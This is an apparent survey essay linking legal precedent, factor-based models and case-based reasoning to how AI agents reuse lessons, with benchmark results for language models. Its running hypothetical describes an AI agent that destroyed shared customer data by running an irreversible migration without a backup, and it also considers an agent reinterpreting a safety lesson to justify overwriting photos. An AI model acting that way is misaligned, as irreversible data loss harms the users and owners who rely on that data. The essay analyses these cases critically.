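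*No Reasons* (McBride 2018) argues that Lamond misdescribes Raz's theory in important ways. Lamond's view still has a useful practical consequence for an agent. To know whether a fact is new, the agent needs a record of the facts in the source case that supported the opposite conclusion, as well as those that explain the loss. A four-word lesson leaves out the opposing facts. If the database already had automatic nightly copies when the names vanished, and they turned out to be unusable, then "this database has nightly copies" is no ground for skipping the backup next time.

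### Is analogy in law reasoning at all?

Some legal theorists think that relevant similarity doesn't explain how judges decide whether a precedent applies. Alexander (1996), in *Bad Beginnings*, calls analogical reasoning in law "a fantasy". He and Sherwin later argued that a judge can find two cases alike in only two ways. The judge may sense the likeness, but a hunch isn't reasoning and can't constrain anyone. Or the judge may deduce it from a principle, but then the principle determines the outcome of the new case and the precedent plays no part.

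Rigoni's reply to the second half of the dilemma seems right. Suppose two shops are alike for the purposes of nuisance law if they pose the same danger to children nearby. Since adult bookshops and adult video shops pose the same danger, this principle implies that courts should treat them alike, but not that either is a nuisance. The court has to use the earlier case to decide that. The principle works like one of Davies and Russell's determination rules, which specify what matters but leave the answer to be found in the past case.

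Rigoni compares judges' hunches to a baseball player's skill at catching. Training shapes the skill, and some ways of catching are plainly wrong even if no single way is right. He adds that Alexander and Sherwin themselves rely on know-how when they explain how judges interpret rules. This shows only that analogy is no worse than rule-following, and it gives no reason to trust a hunch when nobody has checked the training behind it.

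Schauer's *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* (2007) contrasts analogy with precedent, which binds even a judge who disagrees with it. People tend to choose the analogy that suits them. Rigoni gives the example of a president who wants to invade Iraq and so compares it to Germany in the 1930s. But he answers that judges can bend rules to suit themselves too. He is probably right, and the US Supreme Court's record isn't encouraging for either side. Schauer's *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* reports that, in most empirical studies, the Court's earlier decisions rarely explain how it rules, although its opinions constantly cite them.

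Sherwin (2006) argues that looking at past cases broadens judges' perspective and helps them foresee the consequences of a proposed rule, even if analogy is not otherwise defensible. Stevens thinks both rule-based and analogical accounts can be repaired, but prefers analogy for a similar reason: comparing cases draws the judge's attention to the strongest argument for following the precedent and to possible grounds for distinguishing it.

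### Precedents bind, and lessons are evidence

Vaughan thought a court should not follow a decision it believes is wrong, since that would treat every later litigant unjustly because a court had treated an earlier one unjustly. Equal treatment is only a partial reason to follow such a decision. If an innocent buyer and the original owner both have good claims to stolen goods, the law may reasonably favour either, and once a court has chosen, later owners and buyers can fairly expect the same. But equality doesn't require a court to repeat a mistake. Predictability is a better reason, because judges disagree with one another and people can plan more easily if each judge doesn't start afresh. Schauer concludes that the point of precedent is to make judges disregard even some *relevant* differences.

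An agent has little reason to do that with a lesson. Usually nobody has made plans that rely on its note about migrations. The note is evidence about what works, so its weight should depend on how sound the original diagnosis was and what the agent has learned since. If the lesson turns out to be wrong, the agent can correct or drop it without waiting for a higher court. But if the note records that the shop's owner told the agent never to touch the live database without asking, the agent should not ignore that order just because it doubts her reasons.

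Persuasive precedent, which a court considers but need not follow, is closer to a lesson than binding precedent is. Two English courts thought they should follow a Northern Irish decision on materially identical legislation unless it was clearly wrong or they had a compelling reason to depart from it. *Semi-Stare Decisis* (University of London, 2026) describes how the Supreme Court rejected that approach in 2025 because it made such decisions almost binding. An agent makes a similar mistake if it follows every retrieved lesson unless it finds a compelling objection.

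Several legal habits are worth keeping even though lessons aren't binding like precedents. One is Vaughan's test for dicta, which also works on lessons. In the reflection about the mug and the desk lamp, for example, the remark about search order was a dictum, because the agent later succeeded without following it.

The duty to follow or distinguish is useful too, as a discipline. An agent that sets a lesson aside should be able to name a difference and explain why it matters to the reason behind the lesson. It should then check whether its exception would also have excused the original failure. If so, the agent isn't distinguishing the lesson but rejecting it, and it needs evidence that the lesson was wrong, not just that today's job is different. (Repairing a lesson and narrowing its scope are separate tasks.)

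Courts must follow or distinguish a precedent whose ratio covers the new case. Beyond the ratio they have only analogies, which they are free to decline, and a judge who does so may be showing proper caution. The same restraint would harm an agent, because if it treats "migrating" as the limit of its lesson, it will miss the analogy with the photos.

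## Can the distinguishing of cases be computed, and how well do language models do it?

A court may distinguish a precedent only on a difference that matters, and lawyers can argue about which differences do. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have tried to define such differences precisely enough for a program to find them. Much of this work uses American trade secrets law, in which a company (the plaintiff) sues someone (the defendant) for misusing its confidential information.

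The work began with HYPO, a program that Rissland and Ashley described in 1987. HYPO compared trade secret cases along dimensions, such as how many people the plaintiff had told the secret to. Aleven and Ashley then built CATO to teach law students how to argue from cases. CATO replaced the dimensions with 26 factors, which are recurring kinds of fact that favour one side and are either present or absent in a case. For example, it favours the plaintiff if the defendant got the information by deceiving the plaintiff, and it favours the defendant if anyone could learn the information by taking the product apart.

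The rules for arguing are short, as Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, sets them out. In CATO, a side may cite a precedent that went its way if the precedent and the new case share at least one factor in its favour. The opponent can answer with a precedent that went the other way, or can distinguish the first one. Only two kinds of difference count for distinguishing:

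- The precedent contains a factor that favoured its winner, and the new case lacks it.
- The new case contains a factor that favours the other side, and the precedent lacked it.

Any other difference strengthens the argument for the same result in the new case. Suppose a plaintiff won even though it had told outsiders its secret. If the next plaintiff told nobody, the defendant can't use that difference to argue for a different result. The list of differences is finite, unlike Goodman's, because somebody has fixed which properties count and which side each one favours.

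### Emphasising and downplaying a difference

CATO also arranges its factors in a hierarchy. Factors bear on broader concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, and these concerns bear on legal issues, such as whether the information was a trade secret. The two sides can use the hierarchy to argue about how much a difference matters.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a distinction. In the precedent, company B lost its case because it had taken no security measures. Company A has taken none either, and it waived its employees' confidentiality agreement, but the former employee it is suing knew that the information was confidential. The employee's knowledge is a distinction because it favours company A and was missing from the precedent. The waiver isn't one, since it only makes company A's position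 worse. Company A's lawyer can emphasise the distinction by pointing out that none of the facts in company B's favour concerned whether the defendant had notice of confidentiality.

Suppose, though, that company B had stamped "confidential" on every page. The employee's lawyer could then downplay the distinction by pointing out that company B had also given notice, in a different way, and still lost.

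The shop's agent might want to overwrite the photos without making a copy because the upload script has passed its automated tests, whereas nobody had tested the migration that lost the names. That difference is a weaker reason to skip the copy if a colleague had read and approved the migration, because tests and approval are both checks for mistakes, and the names were lost despite the approval.

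### The reason model

HYPO and CATO generate arguments for both sides without deciding which side should win. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, instead ask when earlier decisions leave a court no choice. Their account, the reason model, builds on Lamond's idea that a precedent settles a balance of reasons.

A case in this model has three parts: the set X of all the factors present, the outcome, and the reason R. The reason is a set of factors that favour the winner and that the court treated as enough to win. By deciding as it did, the court ranked R above all the opposing factors in X. It follows that any set of factors that includes R also outranks any set drawn from those opposing factors. In symbols, if U is a set of factors for the losing side and V a set for the winning side, then

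U < V whenever U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V.

A later court may decide as it likes, provided that its ranking doesn't contradict the earlier ones, meaning that no two sets U and V may have both U < V and V < U.

To apply this to the shop, let the two outcomes be *stop* (and make a copy first) and *proceed*. Three factors favour stopping: the command cannot be undone (*irreversible*), other people rely on the data (*shared*), and nobody has tried the script before (*untested*). Two favour proceeding: the user is in a hurry (*hurried*), and someone has just taken a snapshot of the data (*snapshot*).

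When the shop lost its customers' names, suppose the factors were irreversible, shared, untested and hurried. The agent proceeded, but its verdict in hindsight was that it should have stopped, and the reason it recorded was {irreversible, shared}. The source case therefore gives the ranking

{hurried} < {irreversible, shared}.

Now take three new jobs, each with a user in a hurry.

The agent is about to overwrite 40,000 shared photos with a script that has worked before, and the change is irreversible. The only reason to proceed is the hurry. Proceeding would therefore rank {irreversible, shared} below {hurried}, which contradicts the source case, so the agent must stop. It doesn't matter whether photos are like database rows, because "database" isn't one of the factors.

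The next case is another untested, irreversible migration on the shared database, but with a fresh snapshot. The agent may still stop. It may also distinguish the source case by proceeding and giving the snapshot as its reason, because the source case had no snapshot and so doesn't settle whether the reason for stopping outweighs one. The agent may not proceed because of the hurry alone, since in the source case the same reason for stopping already outweighed hurry.

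The last job is an untested, irreversible migration on a scratch database that only the agent uses. The recorded reason applies only when the database is shared and the migration is irreversible, so the rule doesn't cover this job. The user's hurry is therefore enough reason for the agent to proceed, and it doesn't need to distinguish the earlier case.

Checking every possible pair of sets would take far too long with many factors, but it isn't necessary. Prakken proved that, as long as the stored cases don't contradict one another, an outcome is forced exactly when some past case with that outcome has no relevant difference from the new one. A program therefore only has to check, for each past case, that the new case contains every factor in R and no opposing factor that the past case lacked.

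A rival account, the result model, ignores the court's stated reason. It forces an outcome only if the new case is at least as strong for that outcome as the old one was, counting *every* factor that favoured the winner. The two models disagree about the photos:

| New job | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|
| **Photos, script has worked before** | No relevant difference: must stop | *Untested* is missing: may proceed |
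| **Migration with a fresh snapshot** | *Snapshot* is new: may proceed | *Snapshot* is new: may proceed |
| **Migration on a scratch database** | *Shared* is missing: may proceed | *Shared* is missing: may proceed |
| **The first migration again, but with a patient user** | No relevant difference: must stop | No relevant difference: must stop |

The reason model applies the lesson to the photos because it accepts the agent's diagnosis that the script's novelty was not essential. If that diagnosis was wrong, the mistake will affect every job that is irreversible and shared. The result model is safer against a bad diagnosis, but only because it applies the lesson to very few cases.

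In the reason model, a decision that distinguishes a precedent becomes a precedent itself, which suits courts better than agents. If the agent proceeds with a migration because it has a snapshot, the model requires it to proceed the next time it has a snapshot and no further reason to stop. But one migration that went well is poor evidence that snapshots are always enough.

The model also requires past cases to agree with one another, while an agent's notes may well conflict. The original definition would then forbid every decision, because no decision could make the store consistent. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), Canavotto works out a remedy that Horty had suggested, under which a new decision may not add any *new* contradiction. Canavotto proved that at least one decision is then always allowed, however badly the old cases conflict, and that a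 court never has to decide the same case both ways. An agent could therefore keep using a store that contains conflicting lessons, but the remedy doesn't help it find out which of two conflicting lessons is wrong.

### When a later court rewrites the reason

The reason model depends on a precedent's stated reason staying fixed, but later courts sometimes reinterpret it. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, imagines a court ruling that an airline discriminated against a passenger by refusing to carry a dog, because the dog was an assistance animal. The dog was also on a leash, but the court didn't rely on that. A later court deciding a case about an assistance dog without a leash could declare that the first decision really rested on both facts, so that the precedent no longer covers the new case. The House of Lords similarly narrowed an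 old doctrine that protected employers when one employee injured another, by reinterpreting the earlier cases as limited to employees engaged in the same activity.

If courts may do this freely, they can repeat it for every precedent until each reason includes every fact that favoured the winner. Mullins proves that the reason model then forces exactly the same decisions as the result model, so the reasons courts give would no longer constrain anyone.

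Horty replies that rewriting a reason is a way of overruling the precedent without admitting it, not a way of distinguishing it. The formal model supports him, because distinguishing adds a ranking and keeps the old ones, whereas rewriting a reason removes rankings. Mullins accepts that rewriting is overruling, but of a restrained kind, since the facts and outcome of the old case still bind. He doesn't think the reply fully rescues the model, because courts do reread precedents, and he suggests that the reasons stated in precedents constrain later courts only informally.

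An agent that wants to continue with the photos could do the same. It could decide that the names were lost because the change was irreversible, shared *and untested*, so the lesson doesn't apply to the upload script, which has worked before. That may be true, but the agent would need new evidence about the lost names to justify it, and it has none.

The agent could instead openly count "the script has worked before" as a new factor in favour of proceeding, which would be distinguishing the source case in the ordinary way. Mullins thinks this works in simple examples but not as a general policy, because the absence of a fact that favours one side isn't always a point for the other. For example, a bribe helps the plaintiff in a trade secrets case, but the lack of one doesn't help the defendant. Missing information also doesn't show that a fact is absent. A court that has heard nothing about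 a leash can't conclude that the dog was loose, and an agent that finds no mention of earlier runs can't conclude that the script is new.

### How well language models find the differences that matter

Zhang and colleagues turned CATO's scheme into a test for language models. A program generated pairs of cases by drawing on CATO's factors, with four factors in each case, and worked out the right answers by fixed rules. There were three tasks, with 253 instances of each:

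1. List every distinction between the new case and the precedent, of either kind described above.
2. Given one distinction and the hierarchy, decide whether a party could emphasise it and whether the opponent could downplay it.
3. List every *significant* distinction, meaning one that a party can emphasise and the opponent cannot downplay.

Links in the hierarchy can be strong or weak, which complicates the second task. A factor with only a weak link to a concern does not support that concern if a factor for the other side has a strong link to it. In the third task, the model had to do this for every distinction, and its answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right.

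All six models scored 100% on the first task but did much worse on the others. The table also gives the average number of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model produces while working towards its answer) for right and wrong answers on the second task.

| Model | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions | Tokens when right | Tokens when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 92.09% | 23.32% | 3,081 | 4,456 |
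| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 85.77% | 21.74% | 2,977 | 2,951 |
| **Qwen3-235B, thinking** | 78.66% | 33.99% | 9,246 | 10,872 |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 77.08% | 22.53% | 1,568 | 1,865 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 64.82% | 11.46% | 5,088 | 5,250 |
| **Qwen3-235B, non-thinking** | 30.04% | 0.00% | – | – |

Some of the steep drop in scores on the third task comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. If a model judges each distinction correctly 78.66% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all of four distinctions right about 38% of the time. The thinking version of Qwen3 scored 34%, which is close. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives 72% for four distinctions and 52% for eight, the most that two four-factor cases can have, but it scored only 23%. The comparison is rough, because the program tailored its scenarios to each task, but it suggests that GPT-5 had some trouble with the combined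 task that accumulated small errors don't explain.

In one example, gpt-oss-120b wrongly identified a significant distinction between a new case and a precedent that the defendant had won. The new defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's, unlike in the precedent. The model called this difference significant because it found nothing in the precedent that supported the same issues. It overlooked that the earlier defendant had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supports one of those issues in a different way. If a lawyer had relied on the distinction, the other side could easily have rebutted it.

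The paper's title comes from the token counts. GPT-5 used 45% more tokens on the second task when it was wrong than when it was right. Most of the other models also used more on their wrong answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. This is weak evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because hard cases probably both take longer and go wrong more often, as they do for people. A better comparison is between the two versions of Qwen3, where reasoning raised the score from 30% to 79% on the second task and from 0% to 34% on the third.

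All of these models date from 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. An agent also doesn't need to do this task by reasoning in text. A program computed the right answers from the factors and the hierarchy, and an agent that can run code could do the same. But such a program can't read an account of a job and decide which factors are present. Zhang and colleagues supplied the factors, so their test didn't measure whether models can do that.

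*CaseHOLD*, an older test, gives a model an excerpt from a real court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model must pick what that case held from five similarly worded candidates. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) modifies this test. In 1,670 of its 5,314 items, it replaces the correct holding and makes "none of these" the right answer. A model that always picks the closest-sounding holding will get all of those items wrong.

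### Finding factors in plain text

An agent's notes are usually prose, with no factors marked. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) explores how to use past cases written this way. The cases were invented credit card applications, built from ten factors such as a stable job or a history of late payments. The new application was a list of factors, but the past ones were short stories. For each story, a language model judged whether the new applicant's factors covered everything in it and, if so, identified the story's factors. A conventional program then worked out the decision.

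With GPT-4o as the language model and all ten factors present in the new case, this hybrid reached the right decision at least 96% of the time. A single prompt containing all the cases was right at most 80% of the time. With only six factors, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 46% or less, and the single prompt did better. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows.

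A simpler explanation for much of this is that the models tended to call past cases relevant when they weren't. When the new case has all ten factors, every past case is relevant, so a model that always answers yes makes no mistakes. When it has six, only about one past case in sixteen is relevant, and the same model would be wrong about the other fifteen. The result with six factors is the better guide for an agent with a large store of lessons, few of which fit any given job. The tendency also appears outside law and in newer models. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), seven of 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, often gave the answer that a constraint called for even when the constraint was absent.

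Whatever trouble models have with distinguishing cases, they do seem to register the factors. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for CATO's 26 factors in the activations of three small open models, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They had language models write nearly 7,000 short passages that each expressed a factor and 901 that expressed none. For each factor, they trained a simple classifier to detect from the activations whether a passage contained it. On new passages, the classifiers were almost perfect for every factor in all three models. Even a single well-chosen internal feature separated the passages with a factor from the rest quite reliably.

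A classifier that only counted words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the activations may reflect the usual wording of a factor and not the legal idea. In the smallest model, the best single feature for "someone *could* reverse-engineer the product" was also the best one for "the defendant *did* reverse-engineer it", although these are different factors in law. A backup that someone could restore and a backup that someone has restored differ in the same way. The study also did not test whether the models use this information when they answer.

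### Who chooses the factors?

In all these experiments, apart from the reading of the stories, the hardest work was done before the test began. Horty and Bench-Capon say they assume that an analyst has already described each case in terms of factors and that the reason for each decision is plain, though judges rarely state either explicitly. They warn against counting factors, because the number depends partly on the analysis and one factor may outweigh several. If two facts that separately favour different sides have a special effect together, the analyst has to notice this and add the combination as another factor.

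A language model can help to draw up the list. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo the relevant parts of 50 American court opinions about whether police had reasonable grounds to detain a driver they suspected of carrying drugs. The model proposed rough factors, such as unusual nervousness or a story that kept changing. Then either a person or a language model tidied the list, following the same written guidelines. The researchers scored each list by how well its factors predicted the courts' decisions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best score was 0.56 for the list the person tidied and 0.36 for the fully automatic one. Factors that experts had defined and marked by hand reached 0.66. The person wasn't an expert and had read only three of these cases, so even a little human editing seems to have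 helped a lot. But the test set held only about 35 cases, and the language models are now old.

Courts leave hundreds of opinions to learn from, but the shop's agent has only one lost column of names, and the result depends on which factors it chooses. If it defines *irreversible* as "nobody can restore the data" instead of "the command has no undo", the rule no longer covers the new migration once there is a fresh snapshot, and the agent may proceed merely because the user is in a hurry. If it records the reason for stopping as {database, irreversible}, which fits the lost names equally well, a program could compute every step correctly and still allow the agent to overwrite the photos, because they aren't in a database and the program would treat that as a relevant difference.

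## How do case-based reasoning systems choose and adapt a past case?

An agent that correctly judges that the backup lesson applies to the photos still has to work out how to back them up, because a database backup command doesn't copy photos. HYPO and CATO avoid this problem because they only produce arguments. They belong to the wider field of case-based reasoning, in which programs solve a new problem by finding an old one and reusing its solution. Many of these programs have to produce something that works, such as a recipe or a piece of software, so they must choose an old solution and then adapt it to the new problem.

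Aamodt and Plaza, in *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994), gave the field its standard description, a cycle of four steps:

1. **Retrieve** the past case most similar to the new problem.
2. **Reuse** its solution, by copying or adapting it.
3. **Revise** the result: test it in the world or in a model and, if it fails, find out why and repair it.
4. **Retain** whatever may help later, which can include the failure.

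A program can adapt an old solution in two ways. It can change the solution directly, for example by replacing "back up the database" with "copy the photo folder". Or it can replay the method that produced the solution, working out again what the job could destroy, which tool copies that kind of thing, and whether the copy can be restored. Replaying suits jobs that look different on the surface, but it only works if the stored case includes the reasoning as well as the answer.

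### How weights decide which case comes back

Aamodt and Plaza describe a doctor who remembers an earlier patient because the two share important symptoms, and not because they have the same hair colour. A program needs a number for "important". The usual method, which Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, write out for language-model agents, compares the new problem q with each past problem P one feature at a time and adds up the results:

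sim(q, P) = Σ_j w_j · sim_j(q_j, p_j).

Here sim_j measures how alike the two problems are on feature j, and w_j is the weight of that feature. The program retrieves the case with the highest total (the nearest neighbour), or every case above some threshold.

Suppose the shop's agent is about to overwrite the photos and has two past failures in its store. One is the lost names. In the other, an agent added small preview images next to the product photos, which slowed the website down, and the lesson was "compress images before uploading". Nobody had copied the photos that time either, but the job didn't destroy anything. The table gives each past case's similarity to the new job, with invented numbers:

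| | Lost names | Slow previews |
|---|---|---|
| **Kind of content** | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Whether the job destroys old content** | 1 | 0 |
| **Whether a copy exists** | 1 | 1 |
| **Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2** | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| **Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4** | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The agent gets advice about compression with the first set of weights and the warning it needs with the second. If the last two features share the remaining weight equally, the case about the lost names ranks first whenever the kind of content has a weight below about 0.42.

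Programs have set these weights in several ways. PROTOS, a classification program from the 1980s, recorded how important each feature was to each case's solution. PATDEX, which diagnosed technical faults, kept a separate weight for each feature under each diagnosis and adjusted the weights after each success or failure. Separate weights make sense because a feature that matters a lot to one lesson may not matter at all to another.

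Even with good weights, a match on one feature can make up for a mismatch on another, because the scores are added together. For example, a new migration might delete a column from a database that somebody has just copied. With the second set of weights, it matches the case of the lost names on content and destruction, which gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. A program with a threshold of 0.5 would retrieve the lesson, although the copy removes the danger. The names were lost because two conditions held together, and a weighted sum can't express that.

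### Reminders that begin with a failed expectation

Aamodt and Plaza trace the field to Roger Schank's 1982 theory of memory and reminding. Schank thought that people often remember an old episode because an expectation has just failed in the same way as before. In his best-known example, a man complains that his wife won't cook his steak as rare as he likes it, and his friend remembers a barber in England who wouldn't cut his hair as short as he asked. Steaks and haircuts have little in common, but in both stories someone could have done what was asked and chose not to.

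Riesbeck's *Failure-Driven Reminding for Incremental Learning* turns this idea into a mechanism for programs that understand stories. When a rule fails, the program attaches a record of the failure and its correction to the rule, without changing the rule itself. If the rule fails again, the program retrieves the earlier exceptions and changes the rule only if it can group the exceptions into classes. This caution is sensible because a single failure can have many explanations.

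The shop's agent might have relied on the rule "if a script finishes without an error, the data is safe". If it stored the memory of the lost names with that rule, it would recall them as soon as the photos vanished in the same way, however different the two jobs sounded. The memory could help it explain the new loss. Schank and Leake (1989) proposed that programs build new explanations from old ones in this way, even when the old ones are hard to apply. But the agent would remember the names too late to save the photos. To prevent a loss, it has to remember the earlier case before its expectation fails.

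### CHEF and the soggy broccoli

A planner that Hammond described in *CHEF* (1986) gets the reminder in time. CHEF creates Szechwan recipes by changing old ones. When a user wants a stir-fry with beef and broccoli, it adapts an earlier recipe and runs the new one through a simulation of the kitchen. The broccoli comes out soggy, and CHEF responds in several steps:

1. **Explain the failure.** CHEF traces the sogginess back through its causal rules. Beef releases water as it fries, and broccoli that fries in water goes soggy.
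2. **Repair the plan.** The explanation shows that the two ingredients have to cook separately. The new recipe fries the broccoli, takes it out, fries the beef and then combines them.
3. **Store the plan** under the goals it satisfies and the problem it avoids.
4. **Index the failure by the features that predict it.** Other meats release water too, and other crisp vegetables go soggy. CHEF therefore links the failure to any stir-fry that combines meat with a crisp vegetable.
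5. **Anticipate the problem.** Later a user wants chicken with snow peas. Those features are present, so CHEF predicts a soggy vegetable before it has chosen a recipe. It looks for a plan that avoids this, finds the repaired beef and broccoli recipe, and changes the ingredients.

*Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures* (Hammond, 1986) contrasts this approach with "create and debug", in which a planner writes a plan and then fixes what goes wrong.

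The fourth step is the most useful one for an agent with lessons. "Soggy broccoli" would be a poor index because no soggy broccoli exists when the cook is choosing a recipe. "Lost customer names" is a poor index for the same reason. Before starting a job, the agent can see or check whether it replaces old content and whether a copy exists. If the agent files the lesson under jobs that replace old content with no copy, the photo job will bring it up, but the job on the freshly copied database won't.

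CHEF had two advantages that the shop's agent lacks. It cooked in simulation, so it could fail any number of times, and it had a causal model of the kitchen that Aamodt and Plaza describe as "assumed to be strong enough" to guide repairs. An agent without such a model may blame the late hour for the lost names. If it then carefully indexes the failure under that wrong cause, it will expect trouble from every job at night and none from overwriting the photos at noon.

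### Choosing the case that is easiest to adapt

CHEF changed which problems a program checks for when it retrieves a case. In the mid-1990s, Smyth and Keane proposed in *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design* that a program should retrieve the case that is easiest to adapt, rather than the most similar one. A program has to adapt whatever it retrieves, and the most similar case may be hard or impossible to adapt.

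Their system, Déjà Vu, wrote control software for vehicles that carry coils of steel around a mill. It used two kinds of knowledge to adapt past cases. A "specialist" makes one local change, such as turning a movement at one speed into a movement at two speeds. A "strategy" deals with side effects of these changes, such as when a faster vehicle uses so much power that it stops before it arrives.

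Déjà Vu uses the same adaptation knowledge to retrieve cases. It first discards every case that no specialist could help to adapt to the new problem. It then compares the remaining cases with the problem feature by feature, allowing a match only if a specialist can handle the difference, and drops any case that leaves part of the problem unmatched. Finally, it estimates how much adaptation each remaining case would need from the specialists and strategies, and picks the one that needs the least.

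In one example, the new job is to move a loaded vehicle at two speeds, but the only stored case is about moving an empty vehicle at one speed between different places. Déjà Vu can still use the case because it has specialists for all of these differences. During retrieval, it also flags that the extra speed may exhaust the power and that the height of the carrying platform must suit the coil.

Smyth and Keane compared adaptation-guided retrieval with a standard similarity measure on 45 problems. When all 45 stored cases came from one mill layout, adaptation-guided retrieval found the most adaptable case every time, and the similarity measure found it 70% of the time. With 120 cases from eight layouts, the figures were 100% and 12%. The similarity measure tended to select cases from the same mill as the new problem because they mentioned the same vehicles and places. Cases from other mills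 were often easier to adapt.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test defined the right answer as what the method estimates. The whole system's running time is better evidence. With 100 stored cases, Déjà Vu solved the 45 problems in 120 seconds, while a version with the same adaptation knowledge that retrieved cases by similarity took 280 seconds.

For lessons, ease of adaptation works only as a second test. "Compress images before uploading" applies to the photo job unchanged, while the backup lesson needs a different tool and a different way of checking the copy. An agent that took the easiest lesson would compress the photos without backing them up, and then lose them. It should first identify which lessons address a danger that is present, as CHEF does, and then which of those it knows how to carry out.

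### Memento: learning which case to retrieve

Déjà Vu's designers had to write its specialists by hand. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent learn from its results which cases are worth retrieving. The agent answers research questions using web searches and other tools. One language model plans and another carries out the plan. A case bank stores each past task with its final plan and a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. Neither model changes during learning.

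The paper describes the agent as a decision process with a memory. In a situation s with case bank M, the probability that the agent takes action a is

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p_LLM(a | s, c).

The first factor, μ, is the retrieval policy, which gives the probability of choosing case c. The second is the probability that the language model takes action a after reading that case. Suppose the photo agent retrieves the case about lost names with probability 0.7 and the case about slow previews with probability 0.3. If it makes a copy 90% of the time after reading the first and 20% of the time after reading the second, it will make a copy with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Training changes only μ, so perfect retrieval would raise this probability to at most 0.9. The other 10% of the time, the model would read the right case and still not make a copy.

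In the general theory, the agent learns a value Q for each case, which is the reward it can expect if it retrieves that case now. The best policy then chooses cases with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where a larger α makes the agent try a wider range of cases. In practice Memento's planner uses something simpler. A small neural network takes the task and a case and outputs Q(s, c), the estimated probability that the agent will succeed with that case as a reference. After each task, with result r equal to 1 or 0, training reduces the loss

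−r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c)),

which pushes Q up after a success and down after a failure. The agent then retrieves the cases with the highest Q. This is a real alternative to similarity, because a case that sounds close but keeps leading to failures will sink in the ranking. Its weakness is that a success doesn't show that the case helped. The model might have managed just as well without it.

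Using models from 2025, Memento scored 87.88% on the best of three attempts at the public part of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools. Its case bank filled up over three passes through those same questions, so later attempts may have drawn on earlier ones. It scored 79.40% on GAIA's hidden test questions. Neither GAIA score isolates the effect of memory. On seven sets of factual questions, the case bank raised the average score from 72.2% to 80.4%. Cases from four of the sets improved results on the other three by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

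Another comparison in the paper gives a much smaller effect. The agent went through the questions five times:

| | First pass | Fifth pass |
|---|---|---|
| **No case bank** | 78.65% | 84.47% |
| **Retrieval by similarity** | 79.84% | 84.85% |
| **Learned retrieval** | 80.46% | 85.44% |

The agent without a case bank also improved by almost six points, so most of the rise must come from something other than the case bank. Learned retrieval beat similarity by at most about one point on any pass. That gain is small, but surface similarity may mislead an agent more on other tasks than on factual questions.

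### What current agents keep of the cycle

Agents built on language models still retrieve past cases and usually retain new ones, but the language model now does the adaptation. In the formal model of Hatalis and colleagues, a single call to the language model selects the useful parts of old solutions, changes them and combines them. This improves on hand-written specialists because a language model can turn advice about databases into advice about photos without anyone having planned for it.

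Revision is the most neglected step. Hatalis and colleagues list it as part of the cycle, but their mathematical model covers only retrieval, adaptation and learning. Memento treats "reuse and revise" as a single step performed by the language model. Its planner can change course during a task, but when a task fails, the case bank records the final plan and a score of 0, but not the cause. A model that later retrieves the case can't tell from the record which part of the plan caused the failure.

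Some systems analyse failures, but in less depth than CHEF. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into standard types, such as timeouts and wrongly formatted data, and turns them into rules for the prompt, such as a reminder to recheck the format of each field. But a timeout is a symptom with many possible causes, so an agent that knows only that an earlier job timed out can't tell which new jobs are at risk.

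Stocker, in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026), added a case bank to a Microsoft agent that enters data science competitions. The system keeps an attempt as a case only if the code ran, produced a score, beat the best score so far and wasn't a near-copy of an existing case. If the code crashed or gave no score, the attempt goes into a separate index of failures, which the system later searches by embedding to warn the agent. If the code ran but didn't improve the score, the system usually keeps no record of the attempt. The agent can therefore learn which approaches crash, but it may repeatedly try a plausible idea that doesn't help. In a small trial on two competitions, the case bank slightly raised accuracy on one (0.8147 against 0.8098), but the agent without it improved more on the other.

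Revision survives best in writing code, where a failure often produces an error message. The Microsoft agent has a component called CoSTEER that repairs its programs. When a program fails, CoSTEER searches for similar past errors, rather than similar tasks, and shows the model how it fixed them. This is close to Schank's reminding and has the same limit, because it starts only after a visible failure. The script that lost the customers' names, for example, could have finished without an error message.

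## Why do people miss useful analogies and accept false ones?

The friend in Schank's example heard about a steak and remembered a haircut, though the two stories share little except their structure. In experiments, psychologists found that most people don't make such connections, even if they learned the story they need a few minutes earlier.

### The general and the tumour

The best-known test uses a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

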